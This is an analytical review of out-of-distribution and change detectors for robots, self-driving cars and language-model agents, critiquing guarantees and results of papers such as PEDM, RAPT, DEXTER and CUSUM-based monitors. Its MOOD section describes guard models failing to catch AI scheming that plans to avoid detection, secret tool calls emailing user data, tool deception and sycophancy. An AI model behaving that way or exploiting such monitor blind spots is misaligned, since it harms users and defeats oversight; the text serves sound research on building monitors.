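PEDM can miss unfamiliar states, such as those in an annex the robot has never visited, if its model still predicts well there. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of OOD execution. In *state-based* OOD execution, the agent reaches a state whose outcomes are highly random or one that it met too rarely in training, such as a state in the annex. In *environment-based* OOD execution, the transition function differs from the one in training, as it does on the wet floor.

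The detector uses five *conditional variational autoencoders*, which compress the next state into a short random code and rebuild it, using the current state in both steps. The networks train on transitions from the trained policy, so they should rebuild common transitions accurately and rare ones badly. The action isn't a separate input because the fixed policy determines it from the current state.

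To calibrate the detector, Prashant and colleagues run the agent for M more steps in the training environment. The five networks each produce one reconstruction error per step, and the 5M errors are sorted from smallest to largest. They choose a number δ between 0 and 1 and use the error at position δ · 5M as the threshold r. The detector raises an alarm when all five networks' errors reach r. According to the paper, this guarantees a true positive rate, or recall, of 1 − δ.

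The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. With a single network and δ = 0.05, the threshold r is the 5th percentile of the normal errors, so about 95% of normal transitions reach it too. *Conformal prediction*, the method behind the guarantee, only covers new transitions that are exchangeable with the calibration transitions, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. The error of such a transition will reach r with a probability of at least 95%.

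Extending this to shifted transitions requires assuming that their errors tend to be at least as large as those of normal transitions. Recall is then at least 95%, but the false positive rate is also about 95%. A detector that flagged 95% of transitions at random would meet the same guarantee. If the operator instead sets δ to 0.95 to hold the false positive rate to about 5%, the guaranteed recall is also only 5%.

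Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing high recall leads to a high false positive rate, and they use five networks to reduce it. However, requiring all five to agree also lowers the guaranteed recall. With δ = 0.05, each network can miss 5% of transitions on average, so together they can miss up to 25%.

Successive steps of an episode aren't exchangeable in general, because each depends on the one before. The guarantee also doesn't cover how soon an alarm comes or whether the shift matters to the task. It no longer holds if the developers retrain the policy, because the calibration errors came from the old one.

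The detector may still be good. Prashant and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments, with 2,000 episodes in each. Half the episodes were unaltered, a quarter had random disturbances to the actions, and a quarter had altered physics, such as gravity anywhere from 0.1 to 50 instead of 10. They reported a relative gain of up to 17% over earlier detectors. That figure comes from LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, where the AUROC for environment-based shifts was 0.762 against PEDM's 0.648, a difference of 11 percentage points. In the other three environments, the relative gain over PEDM was between 2% and 8%.

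The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 for state-based shifts. Sedlmeier and colleagues' uncertainty detector scored slightly lower in two environments and higher in one. These figures don't test the guarantee, because AUROC doesn't depend on δ.

### Humanoid robots at 50 steps a second

A detector on a walking humanoid robot must work quickly, and a missed fault can lead to a fall. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. The monitor runs alongside the control policy 50 times a second and takes about 1.6 of the 20 milliseconds available at each step.

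The monitor is a recurrent network trained on normal runs in simulation. It compresses recent readings from the robot's body sensors, then outputs a mean and variance for each sensor channel. For most tasks it reconstructs the current observation, so it models normal movement rather than the effects of actions. Munn and colleagues got better results for walking at a commanded speed when the monitor instead predicted the current observation from the previous observation and action, as a dynamics model does.

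The score for channel i is its negative log-likelihood ℓᵢ, which is high when a reading falls far outside the predicted spread. Writing ℓ̄ for the average over all channels, the alarm condition is

ℓᵢ > mᵢ + 5σᵢ for any channel i, or ℓ̄ > m + 3σ.

Here mᵢ is the highest score of channel i during calibration and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its scores, while m and σ are the same quantities for the average. These wide margins limit false alarms but reduce sensitivity. The separate channel thresholds recover some of that sensitivity, since most faults affect only a few channels. If one channel in 50 rises to ten times its usual score, the average rises by 18%.

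The calibration data can come from simulation or from the real robot. If the thresholds come from simulation, the monitor shows how the real robot differs from the simulated one, which helped the team find poorly tuned wrist motors. If they come from the real robot, constant differences count as normal and only new ones cause an alarm. However, a fault already present during calibration would also count as normal.

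In simulation, Munn and colleagues allowed false alarms in 0.5% of normal episodes and tested 15 kinds of fault. Their method's recall was between 67% and 75% on the four tasks, compared with 30% to 44% for the best earlier method they tested.

They then calibrated the monitor on three one-minute runs of the real robot and recorded 78 more runs, of which 15 were normal. The other 63 included pushes, collisions, extra loads, delayed signals and motor failures. The monitor caught 54 of the 63 on its own and 56 (89%) with a simple check for readings outside their normal range. None of the three other methods they tested on the full set caught more than 18. The one false alarm came during a deliberately difficult ten-minute run. One false alarm in 15 normal runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, so the test doesn't establish that the false positive rate is low.

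An alarm triggers a response that engineers chose in advance, such as a safe stop, a controlled fall or a recovery movement. The monitor doesn't work out which action is safe. Afterwards, a language model tries to identify the cause from a summary of which channels deviated and when, along with a camera image if one is available. In 16 difficult cases, it picked the right cause from 21 categories 75% of the time.

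### Forecasting further ahead

*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) describes ODiSAR, a transformer that forecasts a window of future states. The aim is to raise the alarm earlier than a detector that waits for the next state. A second output reconstructs the forecast, and the detector flags the window if the reconstruction error is high. The detector also repeats the forecast with a few neurons randomly switched off and uses the variation between forecasts as a measure of confidence.

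Isaku and colleagues compared this with the ordinary error between forecast and outcome. For a simulated ferry in wind, waves and currents, ODiSAR had an AUROC of 0.975, against 0.954 for the ordinary error. For a simulated office robot with noisy position readings, both methods scored 0.965 or 0.966. At the thresholds the researchers used, the gap was much wider, with F1 scores of 0.94 against 0.64 for the ferry and 0.89 against 0.84 for the robot. Most of ODiSAR's advantage therefore seems to come from a better threshold rather than a better ranking of normal and abnormal windows.

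Its confidence measure was less reliable. On the office robot, it marked every forecast as confident, which Isaku and colleagues regard as a sign of overconfidence. Forecasting also cannot anticipate a wet patch before it affects the robot, because forecasts depend on recent readings, which are still normal at that point.

### Where prediction error misleads

A large prediction error may mean that the environment has changed, or just that the model is poor. Mittag and colleagues point out that normal transitions can be hard to predict, for example when an action has several possible outcomes or the network is too small. Contact with the ground is often hard to predict, so a legged robot's model may err every time a foot lands, even on the floor where the robot trained.

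They tried to cancel out this difficulty by training a second model to predict backwards, from the next state to the current one, and comparing the two models' likelihoods, but this worked no better than a single forward model. A simpler correction, comparing the score at each step with its mean and standard deviation at the same step of normal episodes, did help. It triggered the first alarm 16 steps earlier on average than a single correction for all steps. With this correction and some smoothing, their two-model detector reached an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, and ran over 100 times faster. But the correction assumes that step 300, for example, corresponds to roughly the same situation in every episode, which is doubtful for a warehouse robot that takes a different route each time.

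*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) treats a high prediction error as a sign that the policy is also unsure, because the policy and the world model learned from the same data. This is plausible for an unfamiliar state but not for a foot landing, which the policy may handle well even when the model predicts it poorly. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) uses a model that adjusts its predictions to an estimate of the current dynamics. Such a model could adapt to a fault and predict its effects correctly, which would keep the prediction error low, so the detector also checks whether the estimate has moved away from normal.

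Randomness in the environment limits how well even a perfect model can detect OOD transitions. Suppose the robot's turns vary around the commanded angle with a standard deviation of 1°, and the score is the size of the error. A skid that shortens every turn by 3° gives an AUROC of 0.97 for single steps. On a rough floor where turns normally vary by 3°, the same skid gives only 0.64. Prashant and colleagues' definition also counts highly random transitions as OOD even if they were common in training, so a robot that works on a rough floor every day could set off alarms constantly.

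Small, persistent faults are the hardest to catch from single steps. If a worn wheel shortens each turn by 0.1° on the smooth floor, the AUROC is 0.502, barely better than guessing, but after 50 turns in the same direction the robot would be 5° off course if nothing corrected it. Haider and colleagues accept that PEDM misses minor changes, because the 1% disturbances in their tests had almost no effect on the agent's reward. But PEDM also performed poorly on sensors that drifted slowly, with an AUROC of 0.57 in CartPole and 0.63 in a walking task, and Nasvytis and colleagues found that it fails on noise that is correlated over time. Such changes show up as a run of small errors in the same direction, and scoring each transition separately discards that pattern.

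## Accumulating evidence over time

The worn wheel's 0.1° error is hard to detect in a single turn, where 1° of variation is normal, but it becomes detectable over many turns. If a detector adds up the signed errors of n turns, the fault's contribution to the total grows in proportion to n, while the random part grows only with √n because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the AUROC for telling a worn wheel from a sound one is 0.53 after one turn, 0.76 after 100 and 0.98 after 900. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a tutorial on the statistics, uses a shift of exactly this size as its motivating example.

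A detector can decide after each turn whether to stop or keep observing, instead of fixing the number of turns in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares two hypotheses, such as "sound" and "worn". After each observation x, it adds log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) to a running total, where p₁ is the probability density of x under "worn" and p₀ is its density under "sound". The test stops as soon as the total crosses an upper or lower boundary, so clear cases end early.

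A deployed robot's wheel may be sound for months before it wears, so the change begins at an unknown time. In 1954 E. S. Page adapted the running total to detect such changes, in a method called CUSUM, for *cumulative sum*.

### The CUSUM rule

The full method needs the distribution of the data after the change, which operators rarely know. Detectors for agents therefore often use a simpler version, with A_t for the OOD score at step t and Ā for the mean normal score:

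S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + A_t − Ā), starting from S_0 = 0.

The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold. Suppose the mean normal score is 0.20, the threshold is 1.0, and a shift raises every score to 0.35. Each step then adds 0.15:

| Step after the shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A_t | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Sum S_t | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

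The alarm comes at step 7. A detector that compares each score with a one-step threshold of 0.40 never fires, however long the shift lasts.

The reset at zero prevents a long run of normal scores from delaying the alarm for a new fault. Without it, 100 normal steps with scores of 0.18 would lower the robot's sum to −2.0, and the alarm would come 20 steps after the shift instead of 7.

The rule is sensitive to errors in Ā. If the true normal mean is 0.205, S climbs by 0.005 a step and sets off a false alarm after 200 steps.

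Real scores also fluctuate. Suppose they are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If we subtract only the normal mean, S has no tendency to fall, and it reaches 1.0 by chance about once every 125 normal steps. The textbook remedy is to subtract 0.275, the midpoint between the normal mean and the mean expected after a shift. S then falls by an average of 0.075 per normal step and rises by an average of 0.075 per shifted step. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses this version to monitor text from language models.

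| Rule | Threshold | Average steps to a false alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, subtracting 0.20 | 1.0 | about 125 | about 7 |
| CUSUM, subtracting 0.275 | 0.5 | about 9,000 | about 7 |
| CUSUM, subtracting 0.275 | 0.8 | about 830,000 | about 11 |
| Single score | 0.57 | about 9,000 | about 70 |

At the same false-alarm rate, CUSUM detects the change about ten times as fast as the one-step rule here. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 adds four steps of delay and makes false alarms about 90 times rarer. When S tends to fall in normal operation, delay typically grows in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. The best achievable trade-off between delay and false alarms depends on how much the data change.

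The *average run length* is the expected number of steps until an alarm when nothing changes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, describes the usual goal as keeping the average run length above a chosen level while minimizing the average delay in detecting a change. A strict criterion from Gary Lorden uses the average delay for the worst possible change time and the worst possible data before the change. Even with an average run length of 1,000 steps, a normal 200-step episode has roughly an 18% chance of a false alarm.

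### DEXTER and correlated noise

CUSUM can only add up a difference already present in the scores. Nasvytis and colleagues designed a type of fault that leaves one-step scores unchanged on average. They also designed a detector, DEXTER, that analyzes ten steps at once.

DEXTER treats each state dimension, such as the robot's speed, as a separate time series. It uses a standard software library to compute hundreds of features from the last ten values, including the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. It passes these features to an *isolation forest*, a collection of random decision trees fitted to normal data. Each tree splits the data repeatedly at random values until a point stands alone. Unusual points tend to need fewer splits, so the score is higher when the average number of splits is lower. DEXTER has one forest per dimension and averages their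 scores.

DEXTER+C adds a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to DEXTER. Nasvytis and colleagues compute the mean normal score on half of the held-out episodes, then run CUSUM on the other half and record its highest value in each episode. They set the threshold at the value that only 1% of these episodes exceed.

The published procedure resets the sum at zero during deployment but not during calibration. A sum with the reset is never lower than one without it, so the threshold is too low. If the sum behaves like a random walk with no drift, the real false positive rate is about 2% instead of 1%.

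In the main tests, noise is part of normal operation. The researchers trained each policy with random noise that was independent from step to step. At a random moment in the test episode they kept the size of the noise fixed but made it correlated over time:

Y_t = φ · Y_(t−1) + ε_t, or Y_t = φ · Y_(t−2) + ε_t,

where Y_t is the noise at step t, φ sets the strength of the correlation and ε_t is a fresh random value. The effect resembles that of a smudge on the lens. The simplest test has no robot and no task, only the noise itself. "PEDM+C" is PEDM, the ensemble that scores transitions by prediction error, with the same CUSUM rule.

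| Pure time-series test | Correlated with the previous step | Correlated with the step before that |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM, AUROC | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DEXTER, AUROC | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| PEDM+C, average steps to an alarm | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| DEXTER+C, average steps to an alarm | 19.8 | 28.0 |

A miss counts as 200 steps, so PEDM+C never raised an alarm in time. In this test's normal data, the last value doesn't help predict the next, so a well-trained model makes the same prediction at every step. Its errors then depend only on the size of the noise, which hasn't changed, so their mean stays the same and CUSUM has nothing to accumulate. DEXTER can detect the change because correlation is a property of several values together.

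The results are more mixed when a robot or other agent is involved. Nasvytis and colleagues added correlated noise to the observations in three environments, at three strengths. The detector DEXTER had the best AUROC in 17 of 18 settings, while PEDM's averaged 0.59. In another 12 settings the noise altered the state itself, and DEXTER had the best AUROC in 11. But on Reacher, a simulated arm, DEXTER's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.56 when the state noise was correlated with the previous step.

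PEDM does better than DEXTER on severe faults that show up in a single step. For severe changes to CartPole's dynamics, such as a constant push, PEDM's AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00, against 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER. PEDM+C raised the alarm within three steps on average, while DEXTER+C took 50 steps or more. Just after a fault begins, a window of ten steps still contains mostly normal data.

On Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of at least 0.95 for four of the five severe faults, but PEDM+C was slower than DEXTER+C to raise an alarm on three of those four, taking more than 190 steps on each. A detector can score well and still raise alarms late if its threshold is too high.

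Two details make DEXTER's results harder to interpret. DEXTER+C took about as long to react to Reacher's minor faults (44 to 54 steps) as to most of the severe ones (52 to 66 steps), although severe faults should be easier to detect. Some of those alarms may have had little to do with the faults, and AUROC and detection time don't measure how often DEXTER+C raises an alarm on new normal episodes. The researchers also report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This gives full credit to a detector that consistently scores abnormal data lower than normal data, even though an alarm set for high scores would miss the abnormal data.

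Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. This makes sense for a robot that faces both collisions and dirty lenses, as long as the operator plans for false alarms from both detectors.

### Two features instead of hundreds

DEXTER computes 794 features for every window and dimension, which is slow. *DEEDEE* keeps the windows and isolation forests but uses only two features. The abstract describes them as the mean over an episode and a kernel similarity to a summary of the training data. In the method section, both come from a window of ten steps. One is the window's mean, and the other compares the latest value x₁₀ with the nine before it:

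k = s · exp(−d / σ²), where d = Σᵢ (x₁₀ − xᵢ)².

The constants s and σ control the scale and sensitivity, and k is high when the recent values are close to the latest one. The developers tuned σ on 100 extra episodes.

In 12 tests with correlated noise on the observations, DEEDEE's AUROC averaged 0.86, against 0.81 for DEXTER. When the noise altered the state, the averages were 0.79 and 0.70. The paper bases its claim of about five percentage points more accuracy on these results. On 20 tests with changed dynamics, DEEDEE did slightly worse than DEXTER, averaging 0.76 against 0.79. For four of Reacher's five faults, DEEDEE's AUROC was identical for minor and severe versions, which would be unexpected if it were responding to the fault.

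The reduction in computation is much larger, about 600-fold overall according to the paper. Training on 45 episodes took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

The paper does not explain why DEEDEE catches correlated noise when neither feature measures correlation. The likely reason is that correlation changes both features even when the size of the noise stays fixed. If each noise value has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of ten independent values has a standard deviation of only 0.32, because the values largely cancel. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, they cancel much less, and the standard deviation of the mean rises to 0.92. The latest value also stays closer to the earlier ones, which cuts the average d from 18 to about 4.

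### When normal behaviour has several modes

A single normal mean works badly if the agent's environment alternates between easy and difficult periods. Suppose the warehouse robot's normal score is 0.1 in empty aisles and 0.4 in busy ones, and it spends half its time in each, so the overall mean is 0.25. Seven steps in a busy aisle add 1.05 to the sum and set off a false alarm at a threshold of 1.0. A fault that doubles the score in empty aisles to 0.2 adds nothing to the sum, because 0.2 is still below the mean.

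Self-driving cars have this problem when predicting where nearby vehicles will go. The prediction errors are small in routine traffic and larger in crowded or complicated scenes, even when the scenes are familiar. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), CUSUM took 8 samples to detect a shift when it modelled the errors with a single distribution and 3 when it used mixtures of distributions. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gave each mode its own baseline, which cut the detection delay by 30% to 40% when modes lasted long enough for the detector to benefit.

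The car cannot directly observe which mode the traffic is in. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, therefore describe the errors with a *hidden Markov model*. At each step, the traffic is in a low-error or high-error mode, each with its own distribution of errors, and the next mode depends only on the current one. A model with two modes best fit driving data from highways, mixed city traffic, and dense, unstructured traffic.

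Their detector doesn't try to identify the current mode. It collects pairs of successive errors, (e_(t−1), e_t), in blocks of 50 steps and measures the distance D between the pairs in a block and those in normal data. The distance, *maximum mean discrepancy*, uses a kernel to compare whole distributions rather than just their means. CUSUM then adds up the distances:

W = max(0, W_previous + D − ζ).

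Here ζ is an offset used in place of the normal mean. Using pairs of errors can detect a shift that changes how often the modes alternate but not how common each one is. Suppose each mode still occupies half the time, but they now alternate every few steps instead of every few minutes. Single errors keep the same distribution, while pairs of one small and one large error become much more common.

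To test the detector, Guo and Su moved recorded vehicle positions by up to one metre, which raised the average prediction error by 148%. The detector's AUROC was 0.93 on highways, 0.89 in mixed traffic and 0.84 in dense traffic, compared with 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77 for the detector with a separate baseline for each mode. At a comparable rate of false alarms, the detection delay was 15% to 35% shorter. According to the paper's text, occasional extreme errors increase the delay by 6% to 9%, but the increase calculated from its table is 17% to 18%.

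The blocks also delay alarms, because the detector can only raise one at the end of a block. Fifty steps last five seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres.

Guo and Su prove that the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold if ζ is suitably chosen. ζ must be smaller than the distance between normal and shifted data, which no one knows in advance. In their experiments, they set ζ to the average distance of normal blocks. This gives W an average drift of zero in normal operation, as in the CUSUM example that subtracted 0.20, and not the downward drift they state. The time to a false alarm then grows only with about the square of the threshold. A slightly larger ζ would fix this.

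### Monitoring streams from language models

The same ideas apply to a language-model agent that handles one request after another. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a position paper without experiments, proposes recording the prompt, response and any feedback from each interaction and reducing them to a score, such as a measure of factual reliability. The operator chooses a threshold that limits false alarms in a reference period when the system worked well. After an alarm, the operator can recalibrate the system, switch off a feature or ask a person to check.

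Xie's main point is that these scores depend on one another. Users adapt to earlier answers, tool results shape the next prompt, and later turns build on earlier ones. The scores therefore violate standard conformal prediction's assumption of exchangeability. Xie defines a change as a change in the distribution of the next score *given what came before*. For example, a travel agent's replies may normally grow longer and more repetitive toward the end of a booking, and a monitor shouldn't treat that as a fault.

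Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, show what a false-alarm guarantee needs. Their monitor works like a gambler who bets that the data have changed. Before each observation X_t, it picks a function f that it expects to be higher after a change, using only past observations. The return r_t is f(X_t) minus the normal average of f. With a small constant λ for the size of the bet, the gambler's wealth is

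M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) · (1 + λ r_t), starting from M_0 = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when the wealth M_t reaches 1/α. If nothing has changed and the expected return given the past is zero or less, wealth grows by at most 1 per step on average, so the expected wealth at the alarm is no greater than the expected number of steps taken to reach it. Since that wealth is at least 1/α, the average run length must also be at least 1/α. With α = 0.001, for example, false alarms come at least 1,000 steps apart on average.

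The proof still holds if the monitor changes what it looks for. In one version, a language model reads the recent data and proposes yes-or-no questions. When the share of reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88% in a stream of restaurant reviews, the monitor learned to check whether a review mentioned the atmosphere.

The condition on the expected return is hard to meet because no one knows the exact normal average of f. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set. Their theorem requires that the calibration data be independent of the monitored stream and not be used to choose f. It also assumes that the stream's observations are independent of one another, and it holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. In their tests, however, 30 calibration examples were enough to control false alarms.

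Those tests included clinical notes drafted by an AI system at a hospital, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than monitors with a fixed measure. Many doctors reported that the new drafts were better organised and contained less unnecessary text, so the alarm detected a real change but not a failure. Because the notes were separate documents, the result doesn't establish that 30 examples would be enough for successive turns of one conversation.

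Other conditions are also easy to break. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) studied a monitor for systems that retrieve documents before answering. It removed the conditions of the monitor's guarantee one at a time, and the guarantee failed each time. Repeated recalibration was one problem. If each calibration has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 20 is 64%, so the operator has to divide the allowed error among all the calibrations.

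Successive scores can be strongly dependent in practice. Itkin used CUSUM to detect where a language model starts to *hallucinate* (make unsupported statements). The best detector's scores for neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. Over a long stretch of text, this makes the variance of the scores' sum about 22 times as large as it would be if they were independent. A threshold calculated for independent scores would cause far too many false alarms, so Itkin instead set each threshold from the detector's false alarms on text without hallucinations.

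When false alarms were 100 tokens apart on average, the detector caught only 24% of hallucinations, with an average delay of 11.5 tokens. Accumulating evidence contributed little to this speed. Replacing a simple linear score for each token with a better one cut the delay from 30.8 tokens to 17.9, and adding CUSUM cut it to 13.4. The better score without CUSUM also caught more hallucinations (40%), so the final detector may seem faster partly because it misses hallucinations that take longer to detect.

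CUSUM also can't help when a conversation is too short or goes wrong too early. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three language models on keeping track of budgets, warehouse stock and similar records over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions stayed easy. The decline began immediately, so there was no normal period from which to estimate Ā. For the one model with complete data, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy collapsed. A CUSUM designed to detect inconsistent answers would therefore have indicated that the model was working normally.

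Şenol also calculated how large a drop in accuracy a monitor could detect if it did have a normal period and knew which answers were right. In simulations that started from 80% accuracy, a monitor watching one conversation could reliably detect a drop within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations at each turn reduced this to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. The three models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may keep track for longer, but the simulation doesn't depend on the model. Pooling helps detect a fault that affects every conversation, such as a bad software update, but not a fault in a single conversation.

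Even a baseline taken from a reliable normal period can go out of date. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that in groups of language-model agents, a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, while one that keeps updating can come to treat a harmful change as normal if the change is slow enough.

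## Detectors for language-model agents

Every detector described so far compares new data with a record of normal operation. A warehouse robot's record comes from its training runs, but it is less clear what the record should contain for a language-model agent that books travel.

Developers first train an agent's language model to predict text from much of the internet (*pretraining*), then train it on example conversations and on feedback about its answers (*post-training*). The position paper *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) argues that each training stage has its own distribution, as does deployment, and that these distributions interact and are often only partly observable. For example, a request in Welsh to book a ferry probably resembles something from pretraining but may resemble nothing in the post-training examples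 that taught the model to ask before spending money.

Researchers therefore choose a smaller reference set, such as the conversations used to train a safety classifier, a collection of harmless prompts, or logs of successful runs. An alarm then means only that an input is unlike the examples in that set.

### The MOOD benchmark

Many language-model systems include a *guard model*, a classifier that reads a conversation and judges whether it is safe. A guard model may fail on kinds of misbehaviour missing from its training data. This is hard to test with off-the-shelf guard models, because they were trained on vast safety datasets that cover most known kinds of misbehaviour.

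Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. A language model wrote the answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model graded the harm. The researchers kept seven kinds of failure out of this set and used them only for testing. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) and is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name.

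The threshold is the value at which 1% of familiar, safe conversations cause a false alarm. The test data contains 2,160 such conversations, so about 22 of them determine the threshold. The table gives recall at that threshold for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google with nine billion parameters.

| Failure | What the assistant does | Guard model alone | With both OOD scores |
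|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example with a cipher | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Tool deception, missing tools | Invents a tool, or reports success after a tool returned an error | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Tool deception, hidden calls | Secretly calls a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | 0.0% | 0.6% |
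| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and plans how to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into self-destructive behaviour | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | Misbehaves in ways the training set covers | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Average | | 38.8% | 45.7% |

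The two OOD scores are perplexity and Mahalanobis distance. Feng and colleagues computed perplexity with a language model they trained only on the safe conversations. They computed Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's activations at the last token of the conversation, which worked better than the original Gemma model's activations.

The scores need rescaling before they can be added, because Mahalanobis distances typically lie between 50 and 100 and the guard model's outputs are much smaller. The combined score is

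S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x).

Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at the 1% false positive rate. This rule uses no examples of the seven unseen failures, since such examples would not be available in practice. When they use both OOD scores, they normalise and average them to get S_OOD.

Adding both scores raised average recall by about seven percentage points, but the published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unseen failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the best combination still missed about three in five.

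Recall on both kinds of tool deception and on insecure code was close to the 1% expected from flagging conversations at random. The highest recall that any of the nine methods compared achieved on these three sets was 14.7%, on hidden tool calls. That method, a model instructed to grade each conversation against written rules, averaged 18.2% overall. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because their outputs were highly correlated.

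The failures may not have been entirely new to the guard models, since pretraining had surely exposed them to insecure code and probably to jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns which behaviour counts as harmful mostly from post-training, and the low recall supports this. They also had a language model search samples of the training data for the defining feature of each test set. It found matches in at most 4% of conversations for every set except "controlling", where it found them in 7.8% of the guard model's training sample. The researchers attribute most matches to errors by the checking model, but "controlling" is also the failure that the guard model caught most often, so it may be more familiar to the model than the others.

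An alternative approach, training on a greater variety of failures, helped with some unseen failures and did almost nothing for others. The researchers trained a guard model on six of the seven sets and tested it on the seventh, holding out each set in turn. They compared it with six separate guard models, each trained with one extra set, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The model trained on all six sets did much better on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool calls (41% against 24%). On the other five failures it did about the same or slightly worse, and its recall on insecure code was only 2%. The comparison somewhat favours the six separate models, since they have six chances to raise a false alarm.

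Larger models usually helped too. With Qwen2.5, a combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger that had no OOD score. With Gemma, though, the average for the guard model plus both OOD scores fell from 45.7% at nine billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the largest model.

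### Why tool deception escapes

In one MOOD conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Perplexity can miss this error because it averages the few surprising tokens with all the ordinary ones. A sycophantic answer raises the average more because it contains flattering language throughout. *AP-OOD* (2026) addresses this problem with averaging by using information from individual tokens. Its detector improved the detection of out-of-distribution texts in summarisation and translation. A lie about a tool call may be harder to detect, because each of its words can be ordinary.

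Mahalanobis distance fails for a different reason. Feng and colleagues projected the activations of their largest Qwen guard model onto two dimensions, and the familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers lay near the same line, so their distance from the training data added little. Tool deception and insecure code lay further away, and the relative improvement in recall was larger there, but recall had started near zero. Together, that guard model and Mahalanobis distance caught 3.6% of the missing-tool cases, 0.4% of the hidden calls and 3.2% of the insecure code.

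The researchers' explanation is that a network's activations can drop distinctions that its training did not need. In the MOOD training data, tool calls always succeed and are labeled safe, so a guard model can fit the data perfectly without representing whether a call failed. The image classifier that gave dogs almost the same features as cats had the same problem.

### False alarms on harmless text

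A safe conversation can also be unfamiliar. MOOD measures how many such conversations each method flags, using 500 harmless ones machine-translated into Swahili.

| Method | Average recall | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard model + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model + Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard model + both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
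| Guard model + Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

A travel company that used the Mahalanobis combination would block nearly all its Swahili-speaking customers, even with the false positive rate set to 1%, because that rate applies only to conversations like those in the calibration data.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6%, still more than seven times the intended rate, and left average recall unchanged. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove harmless false alarms once they have checked them. The experiment shows that correcting for one known shift can take few examples. But someone first has to notice the alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless, and the next unfamiliar language or file format may need the same treatment.

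MOOD contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the experiment does not test whether the detector can still catch them, and there is reason to doubt that it can. English conversations probably vary very little in the direction that separates them from Swahili ones. Twenty examples are too few to move the mean of a large training set much, but they can greatly increase the variance in that direction. This shrinks all distances in that direction, for harmful conversations as well as harmless ones.

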